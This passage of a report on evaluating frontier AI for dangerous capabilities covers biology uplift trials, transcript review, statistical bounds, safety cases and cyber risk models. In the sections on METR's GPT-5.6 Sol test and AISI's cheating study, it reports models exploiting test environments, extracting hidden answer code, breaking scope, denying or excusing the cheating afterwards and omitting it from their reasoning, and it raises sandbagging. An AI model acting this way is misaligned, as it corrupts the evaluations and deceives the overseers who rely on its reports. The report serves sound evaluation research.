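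Hands-on trials before this one were small. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which novices could attempt a three-day procedure twice, using either ChatGPT and the internet or the internet alone.

### Why planning and laboratory results disagree

Opus 4 was one of the models used in the Active Site laboratory, so differences between models cannot fully explain why it helped so much with plans and so little with laboratory work. A grader can give a plan 63% even if it contains an error that would end the attempt in a laboratory. The share of people who complete the full sequence also cannot exceed the share who complete its hardest stage, and only 16% of the people with models assembled the DNA.

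Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that many participants failed because they used an approach that could not have worked. The models had often given them wrong advice. Many people had instead blamed a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing laboratory work, because the original records showed that 56 people with models had asked for the right materials for assembling DNA but only 12 had succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate in the original records. The 29 may have been abler than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of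 these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts.

If they are right, the trial's result is already out of date for today's models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. Both articles come from SecureBio, the first as a joint analysis with RAND.

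Poor elicitation by the novices is another likely reason for the small effect. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful, which suggests that more use without better technique may not help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A determined attacker would not be limited to 156 hours and could spend months learning to use one model well.

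Other features of the trial also made the work easier than a real attempt. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, let participants do the tasks separately, and chose a harmless virus that is generally simpler to produce than a dangerous one. These substitutions are necessary for safety, but with them, even completing the whole sequence would not show that someone could make a weapon. The uplift on the real task is also hard to predict, because a model might help most with the parts left out, such as planning a laboratory from scratch.

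Models do not always help novices with text-based work. In the on-screen study, they helped novices on nearly every set of questions, but on a long virology task novices scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. Long tasks may give novices more chances to follow bad advice, whether on screen or at the bench.

### Whether strong containment should wait for a trial

Restrictions on biology questions also block legitimate researchers, and question scores can no longer be used to distinguish a model that would help a novice from one that would only impress an expert. A trial can correct mistaken fears. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks, and METR reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and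 Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after people saw the result and one another's forecasts. This is a good case for running more trials, but it would be much harder to defend requiring one before strong containment is imposed.

Controlled trials usually take too long to finish before a model is released. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for over a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, similar to that of some leading biology benchmarks, and considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. It proposes running trials about every six months to check the faster tests that developers run on each model. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows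 they are needed, because safeguards can take months to develop.

The trial's small size is a deeper problem. Even if none of the 77 people with models had succeeded, the true success rate could have been almost 4%. To show with the same confidence that it was below 0.1%, about 3,000 people with models would all have to fail. Even a trial that large would cover only novices, and METR expects trials of expert teams working on new weapons to be substantially harder to design. A group of 77 is also unlikely to include the rare person with unusual talent and persistence, who may account for much of the danger.

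The burden of proof therefore matters more than whether a trial takes place. If a developer had to contain a model only after a trial found significant uplift, a small trial would usually lead to release, and companies would have a reason to keep their trials small. A better rule would require the developer to state in advance how much uplift it needs to rule out, and to recruit enough people to do so. This is feasible in trials with novices when the effect of concern is large. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example, and a trial the size of Active Site's would probably detect it.

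METR's schedule also works only if the developer can tighten its safeguards when a later trial gives a worrying result. A developer that publishes the model's weights cannot do this after release, so it needs the evidence beforehand. Reflection reported that its laboratory trials, intended for more capable models than Beam, were still at an early stage.

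## Scoring the runs and reporting how the result was obtained

In the laboratory trials, people judged the results. On the practice networks, a program scores each run by checking whether the model submitted the contents of the protected file. Testers have to read the transcripts to learn how the model got the contents or why a run failed.

### Reading the transcripts

Few teams have time to read every transcript in full, so they should start with the runs whose scores are most likely to be misleading. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling both passes and failures and looking for odd cases, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that ended at a limit or after a tool error, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

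Testers can then use a scanner, a program or language model that searches all the transcripts for a pattern. Dubois and colleagues built one after models did unexpectedly badly across ten runs of each of Cybench's 40 hacking challenges. A search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because models refuse in varied language. The researchers therefore had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal. Its choices matched a single researcher's labels for 99% of a 400-transcript validation set.

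Testers should also read some transcripts that the scanner did not flag. If they check only the ones it flagged, a scanner that misses half the refusals can look perfect.

Some models in this study gave up, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or the environment was broken. Dubois and colleagues counted this as avoidance. But such a claim is sometimes true, so testers need to check the environment before counting it as avoidance.

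### Six kinds of run

| Kind of run | What happened | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | The model reached the file by a route the rules allow | Count as a success |
| Real failure | The model tried, with working tools and enough budget, and fell short | Count as a failure |
| Refusal | The model declined, stalled or did something else | Rerun with a helpful-only version |
| Broken environment | A tool, the network or the grader malfunctioned | Repair and rerun |
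| Leaked answer | The model came across the solution without breaking a rule | Remove the answer and rerun |
| Cheating | The model broke the rules or exploited a flaw in the test | Report separately, close the loophole and rerun |

Suppose the scoring program counts 37 successes in 100 runs. The testers read the transcripts and find that 25 were real, four came from leaked answers and eight from cheating. The 63 reported failures include 45 real failures, eight refusals and ten runs in a broken environment. That leaves 30 spoiled runs, which are poor evidence either way. Under proper conditions, the model's success rate could be anywhere from 25%, if it failed all 30, to 55%, if it succeeded in all of them. Discarding them gives 25 out of 70, or 36%, but this is a fair estimate only if the spoiled runs were about as hard as the rest. At the earlier price of $16 a run, the testers could repeat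 all 30 for about $480 instead of guessing how they would have gone.

Faulty tests can distort a score as much as a model's behaviour can. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. When they removed those tasks, the share of tasks that a model would solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models. Both figures amount to about ten tasks, so the models had almost never solved a flawed task consistently. However, Kirgis and colleagues developed their criteria for flawed tasks partly by looking at tasks that nearly every model failed, which risks removing some that were merely hard. They reduced that risk by checking each question by hand.

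Runs in which the model cheated are harder to score. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that "a win is a win", since finding an unforeseen shortcut also takes skill. They reply that a test is meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, so testers need to know whether the model would still succeed if the set-up changed slightly. The objection is stronger for dangerous capabilities than for customer service, because criminals ignore rules too. If the model got into the network through a gap the testers had forgotten to close, a criminal might find a similar one at a real company, so the run is some evidence of danger. If it got the answer from the grading software, it showed some skill, but no real company has that software to attack.

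### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon because the result depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks.

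METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. With natural logarithms, the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. That 50% is an average over tasks, and the model may do much better on some than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

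A few cheating runs on long tasks can change the horizon h a lot. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a 16-hour task, with two real successes, two real failures and two cheats. Its success rate is 33% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the testers discard them, and 67% if they count as successes. With β fixed at 1, those rates give horizons of 8, 16 and 32 hours. With β fixed at 0.5, where success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, they give 4, 16 and 64 hours.

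For GPT-5.6 Sol the spread was even wider:

| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Its other runs are a fair guide to what it would have done |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported | Finding the shortcut shows the ability that the task was meant to test |

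METR regarded none of these estimates as a robust measurement. Its tasks cannot give reliable results above 16 hours, and the second and third estimates exceed that limit. So does most of the interval around the first, which extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating runs also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

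METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives the figure of 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The rule makes sense for tracking progress, because it credits a model only for work it has actually done. But it errs in the wrong direction for deciding whether a model is safe, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly will look less capable than it is, just as a model that refuses does.

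So METR instead judged the danger from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR was arguing for an upper bound on the model's ability without measuring that ability. This is reasonable when the threshold is as far off as full automation, since a rough bound may be enough. But a trend cannot predict a sudden jump in ability, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, whose model was being tested.

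### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

A month later, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models try to cheat. The models had to hack a simulated environment to find a hidden flag, while keeping to a stated scope and set of rules. AISI did not prompt the models to cheat, and it counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope or broke a rule.

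To find the cheating, AISI had a language model read the full record of reasoning and actions in each run and label both the run and the individual actions. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating they had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, lists the rates for the five models, with 475 runs each:

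| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each rate would have a standard error of 1 to 2 points. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is therefore probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more. Models often cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, or probing the test software for the answer.

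Many of these attempts may have achieved nothing, and an attempt inflates a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has gone undetected. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successful and in failed runs. If nearly all the cheating is in failed runs, it has hardly raised the score, although those runs may still understate what the model could have done without cheating.

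When asked about their cheating afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some called it allowed behaviour, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was not reliable either, because they often cheated without mentioning it, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Testers therefore have to examine what the model did, which takes time. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. A full time-horizon evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks.

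### What a report has to state

An outsider cannot tell what "25%" means without knowing how the testers got it. The table lists nine things a report should state, beside the closest guidance in *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

| What to state | What a reader could not judge without it | The network's guidance |
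|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model the result covers | Record the version and who served it |
| Safeguards | Whether a low score reflects refusals | Document whether they were on or off, and why |
| Prompts | How much help the wording gave | Record each change, the reason and the effect |
| Tools and scaffold | What the model was able to do | Mostly left to other guides |
| Budget | Whether the score was still rising | Report reasoning effort; long agent runs left to other guides |
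| Number of runs | How much could be luck | Document the number and report the uncertainty |
| Scoring rule | How the testers counted spoiled runs | Document the metric; no rule for counting cheating or refusals |
| Scenario assumptions | Which steps the testers did for the model | State what the evaluation leaves out |
| Elicitation not tried | Whether more effort might raise the score | Record which settings evaluators tried and discarded |

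Under the guidance, evaluators should keep the exact version of the test code and full logs, including those of any model that graded answers. They should check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. If a model mentions that it is being tested, evaluators should report this and discuss how it might affect the result.

The guidance is least complete where dangerous-capability tests most need it. The network wrote it for existing automated tests, mainly sets of questions, and left out tests of agents, human trials, tests of a model's tendencies and the interpretation of results. The network does note that many of the practices also apply to agents, and according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its members plan to focus particularly on agents next. For now, two institutes could both follow the guidance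 but count cheating in opposite ways and publish very different figures for the same runs.

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators share information openly by default and give confidence intervals for almost every result. For example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 may not reflect a real difference. The institute also recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and withhold dangerous test material, attack methods and some test questions, though they can give governments and developers more detail than the public. Evaluators can do this and still follow the list above, because they can describe a prompt in general terms without printing it.

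A short statement can cover the essential facts about the 100 invented runs. The testers used the release version with its filters off and ran it in a simple loop with a command line, no internet access and 100 million tokens per run. They made five runs on each of the twenty networks, with no password supplied and nobody defending. They counted 25 real successes, 45 real failures and 30 spoiled runs. They did not try a helpful-only version or fine-tuning.

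From this, a reader can see that the model succeeded in 25 of 100 runs on undefended networks, and that a criminal who gets past the refusals might do better. With the same set-up, the success rate for those runs could not have exceeded 55%, provided that the 45 failures were real. If the developer then announces that the model can break into well-defended companies, the reader will know that its success against defences is an assumption.

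### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators can only report what a developer lets them find out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation GovAI (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), reports that most have tested models through an API, which lets them send requests to a model on the company's servers. Some get more access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's scaffold, and updated answers to questions about the company's practices. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can switch off developers' cyber filters. But it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave them out of the part of its cheating study that relied on reasoning. A report that lists untried elicitation methods should separate those the evaluators chose to skip from those the developer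 did not allow.

Legal terms also affect what reaches the public. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says both sides informally understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that it did not change any of its conclusions because of the review. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max disclosed the same approval requirement.

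A developer with the right to block reports can bias the public record without changing a word of them. If it blocks the reports with the two most worrying results out of ten evaluations, every published report may be accurate, yet together they will make the models look safer than they are. Readers can allow for this only if they know that all ten evaluations took place.

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to its own risk staff's. METR piloted this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one person spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident, but could not query the model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. The chief executives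 of both companies have since committed to hosting such assessments.

Charnock and colleagues recommend terms under which a developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Evaluators would keep editorial control, say whether any redaction affects their conclusions, and have legal protection for testing within the agreed scope. The proposal mainly concerns how companies use AI internally, and the deep access it calls for may be more than a single capability test needs. But the publication terms would suit capability tests just as well, and would cost a developer much less than giving outsiders desks and laptops.

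## Turning scores into a threat estimate

Even a complete evaluation report covers only what the model did in the test. To estimate the threat, the developer also has to judge what else the model could do, and how much harm people would cause with that ability.

### Ruling an ability in or out

If a model reaches the protected file once, by a route the rules allow, it can do so under those conditions, and later failures don't change that. But one success in 30 runs gives only a rough idea of how often the model would succeed. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.

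Suppose the developer tests a weaker model and it fails all 30 runs. That makes a high success rate very unlikely but doesn't rule out a low one. The usual upper bound is the success rate p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 30 runs, p is about 9.5%. A criminal who succeeded that often and could make 50 independent attempts would get in at least once about 99% of the time.

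| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound for one attempt | Upper bound for 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,422 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |

To keep the bound on the attacker's chance of success across all attempts at 10%, testers need about 28 failed runs for every attempt the attacker could make. By this method, they always have to spend about 28 times as much as the attacker. At the earlier price of $16 a run, 1,422 runs would cost about $23,000, which a developer can easily afford. But the criminal group could pay for about 100,000 runs, and testers would need 2.8 million failed runs to keep the bound at 10% for that many attempts.

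*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, notes that such bounds assume independent trials under the conditions of real use. Repeated runs on the same twenty networks do not meet that assumption. Suppose one company in 50 has a weakness that the model always finds, and the model fails everywhere else. There is a 67% chance that twenty networks modelled on randomly chosen companies would all lack the weakness. The model would then fail every run, and the testers would need more networks to find the weakness. A criminal who used the model once against each of 50 companies would still have a 64% chance of getting into at least one.

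### How much evidence a clean record provides

A record with no harmful results is stronger evidence when harm would otherwise have been common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much stronger. Suppose testers want to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. For a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answer could not double the odds in favour of half that rate.

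If a model gives one harmful answer in 520, that is evidence for a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1%, because at 1% testers would expect about five. But it also proves that the model can produce such an answer, which may be all that matters if one answer could help someone build a weapon.

Better elicitation can provide more evidence than extra runs. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failure then shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of nine. A fixed prompt set would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much if the possible harm rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the team succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Developers therefore need to know how a method performs on both kinds of model, and password-locked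 models are one way to find out. A second failure adds as much evidence as the first only if it is independent, which is unlikely when the same people try the same ideas again.

### The inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue from failed tests that a model is too weak to create unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards. Their safety case has a chain of claims, each supported by more specific ones:

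1. **Overall claim.** Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Risk models.** The developer has identified the important combinations of attacker, method and target, and has tested at least the easiest. One example is a non-expert who looks for flaws in critical infrastructure and exploits them.
3. **Proxy tasks.** Failure on a set of hacking challenges implies failure at the real attack. The developer sets the pass mark by finding out how people of known skill perform, and the model must not raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
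4. **Test set-up.** The tests cover the ways an attacker could use the model, such as asking it questions or building an agent around it.
5. **Elicited score.** The model stayed below the pass mark, and neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging explains why.

The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. For example, a developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on.

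In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that tests can show what a model can do but cannot establish an upper limit on its abilities. Their objections apply to nearly every step in turning scores into a threat estimate.

Any list of risk models may omit an attack the evaluators have not thought of. Goemans and colleagues deal with new kinds of attack by monitoring for them after release and being ready to take the model offline. A developer cannot take a model offline once it has published the weights. Goemans and colleagues also assume that a model unable to help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption is reasonable for people, who usually learn the basics first, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that training may give a model very different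 abilities from a person's, so it could fail a beginner's exercise and still find a flaw that experts would miss.

Proxy tasks have a similar weakness. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of questions correctly, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but not necessarily similar success in real attacks, which are not drawn from any such set. An attacker may also have options that the test did not allow. The results also depend on how closely the test set-up matches reality, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that study volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers.

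The elicited score is probably the weakest part of a threat estimate. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, in one test. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An inability argument based on the 5% score would have failed completely. Goemans and colleagues recommend thorough elicitation, fine-tuning and conservative pass marks. In 2024 they also considered models very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but developers can no longer assume this.

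Doubts about the separate claims add up. If the argument depends on five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, there is only a 59% chance that all five are true. Goemans and colleagues treat claims as either true or false but suggest that future safety cases could assign probabilities to them.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators who are better than the attackers at eliciting a model could, in principle, assess the risk of misuse, though they think current evaluations fall short. For misuse, it is therefore too strong to say as a general rule that evaluations "cannot set an upper limit". The inability argument can work against lone actors for a limited period, on the same premises as the bounding-adversary argument. It is much weaker for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester elicited. It no longer works for cyberattacks with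 OpenAI's Astra models, because OpenAI says they meet its Critical threshold.

### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance a developer leaves between a model's score and the level it considers dangerous. It has to cover sampling error, the elicitation gap, and any gains from better elicitation or further training before the next test.

Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 runs and the threshold is 50%. The margin for sampling error is about 8 points if the runs are independent. Suppose also that a second team usually scores about 6 points higher with the developer's models, and that better methods raise scores by 2 points a month.

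| | Next test in six months | Next test in two months |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 30 | 30 |
| Sampling error | 8 | 8 |
| Elicitation gap | 6 | 6 |
| Progress before the next test | 12 | 4 |
| Score with margin | 56 | 48 |

The model is well below the threshold without a margin, but with one it counts as above the threshold if the next test is six months away and just below if the test is two months away. The developer can therefore avoid stronger containment for now by committing to test more often, provided it can still withdraw or restrict the model.

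The result depends on how the testers estimate each part. If the 100 runs were five attempts at each of twenty networks, and the model always succeeded on some networks and always failed on the rest, the margin for sampling error would be about 17 points instead of 8, which would put the model above the threshold in both columns. Adding the parts is cautious, because the worst case for each may not happen at the same time. But elicitation errors rarely cancel out, since testers are much more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them.

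Developers can estimate the elicitation gap from how much later work raised earlier models' scores. In the METR experiments with GPT-4, OpenAI's later training raised scores far more than METR's improvements did, so a developer that tests an unfinished model may need a much larger margin than one that tests the final version. Both gains were much smaller than the 66 points that Project Naptime added, so a margin based on typical gains can still be far too small.

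The developer needs a forecast to set a margin for progress. In November 2025, OpenAI said it expected its models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future", which is too vague to turn into a margin. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. METR (2025) wrote a template for companies following the code, in which the size of the margin depends on how uncertain the evidence is.

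In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from the same month, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It assumed rapid growth for six months and concluded that, if trends held, further development would pose low risk for the threats it considered. METR said it could not rule out a significant break in the trend.

Later results show why a forecast should start from the whole range. If METR had assumed that the horizon would double every four months, its best estimate for seven months later would have been about 9 hours, and the top of the range about 20. At that point, METR's standard rule gave 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because that figure was not robust and METR had updated its tasks in the meantime. Still, a margin for progress alone would have been too small, while one that also covered sampling error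 would have been enough.

### From ability to expected harm

A margin helps a developer decide whether a model may be above a capability threshold, but it doesn't measure how much harm would follow. To estimate the harm, researchers build risk models that multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year. They get into the network in 30% of attacks and reach the valuable file in 40% of those cases. Once they reach the file, they have a 25% chance of copying it out before anyone stops them. The chance of completing all three steps is 3%, so the 2,000 attempts produce 60 successes. If each success causes $1 million of harm, the expected harm is $60 million a year.

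Suppose a test on the practice networks, with a password supplied, suggests that the model would raise the chance of reaching the file from 40% to 80%. Expected harm doubles to $120 million, and rises to $360 million if the model also makes such crimes easy enough to attract three times as many groups. The test measured only one of the three steps and provided no evidence about the number of groups, which had the larger effect.

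Multiplying the success probabilities of each step is correct only if each probability applies to attackers who have completed the earlier steps. Suppose half the groups succeed at each of three steps 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives 12.5% for the whole attack. The true figure is 26%, because the groups that get past the first step are mostly the skilled ones.

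Errors in the factors also multiply. If each of the four main factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about nine. The true figure could then be anywhere from about $7 million to $540 million, instead of $60 million.

### Two published cyber models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They first used threat reports, police data and case studies to estimate the harm without AI. They then asked experts how each factor in these estimates would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. Finally, they ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and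 combined them, which gave a distribution of possible harm instead of a single figure.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because that alone required about 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

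The AI available in October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase. In the two scenarios where expected harm fell, the simulated experts thought AI would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave ranges that were too narrow, which lowered the averages. For ransomware against small companies, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

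Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add a total of $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime if anyone could use it through an API. They put the harm without AI at about $500 billion, based on an outside estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Input | Murray and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues |
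|---|---|---|
| Harm without AI | Published data and case studies, checked by an expert | Outside estimate of the total, which the researchers divided among types of attack |
| What the model can do | Scores on two benchmarks | Completed attacks on The Last Ones |
| Effect on attackers' numbers and success | Judgement of nine people for one scenario and simulated experts for the full set | Mostly the researchers' own assumptions |
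| Effect on damage per attack | Same experts | Assumed to be none |
| Effect of restricting access | Left out, since attackers have full access | The researchers' own assumptions |

In both studies, tests of AI models provide only one of these inputs, and the link between that input and the harm is a matter of judgement. About 73% of Anterola and colleagues' total comes from low-skilled crime such as phishing, which The Last Ones does not test. The total also leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders. If defenders used AI to cancel the whole increase in low-skilled crime, about $18 billion of the total would remain.

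Anterola and colleagues compare their estimate of total yearly damage with $1 billion, a damage figure from Californian law. Their estimate for public access stays above $1 billion even if harm without AI was only $100 billion, but it still depends on their assumptions about how much AI helps attackers. The comparison is also loose, because the legal figure covers a single incident and theirs adds up many.

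Even the measured input, the success rate, is uncertain because it rests on few attempts. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, which the researchers treat as a success rate of about 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 26% to 88%. They list rates below 5% for older models that failed all ten or all fifteen attempts, but the 95% upper bounds for those results are about 26% and 18%, respectively.

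Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that avoids these problems because it does not use the estimate of harm. A model would need stronger safeguards once the lower bound on its success rate at The Last Ones was above zero, which in practice takes one real success. They want the number of attempts and the token budget set in advance, because even a weak model is likely to succeed once given enough attempts.

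The same kind of risk model is harder to apply to biology. Anterola and colleagues tried and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold. Existing tests mostly cover the planning and knowledge an attacker needs, and researchers have not agreed on how to test AI's effect on some of the later physical stages.

### Whether to use the numbers

Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on risk because they thought a numerical one would suggest more precision than anyone could achieve. Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also want numerical limits. They propose using Bayesian networks, as Murray and colleagues already do. These are diagrams of linked probabilities that researchers can update as evidence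 arrives.

The two published risk models support a limited use of numerical estimates. A developer can use a risk model to find which input affects the result most, and then measure that input. A developer can also compare two ways of releasing the same AI model, because some of the errors will affect both estimates equally. But with inputs this uncertain, an estimate slightly below a limit does not show that the risk is acceptable.

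Companies would also need a limit to compare the estimate with. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. Most of the company cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues compare contain no numbers. Magic's is an exception, and one of its conditions is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break into critical infrastructure.

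The most important input for containment is how many attackers can get access to the model's abilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) splits the chance that an attacker succeeds at a step into the chance of gaining access to those abilities and the chance of succeeding with them, but its experts estimated only the second. Anterola and colleagues calculate that, to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. They offer this as a target for auditors because they had no measurements of how well any company's identity checks, monitoring or jailbreak defences work.

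## Choosing containment on measured, bounded or assumed ability

When a model is ready for release, its developer usually has a rough threat estimate and some unfinished tests, but must still choose containment. Anthropic and OpenAI have based that choice on abilities they had measured, abilities they had argued were below some level, and abilities they had only failed to rule out. Many releases involved more than one kind of evidence, because a developer can know far more about a model's hacking ability than about its ability to help with biology.

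### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

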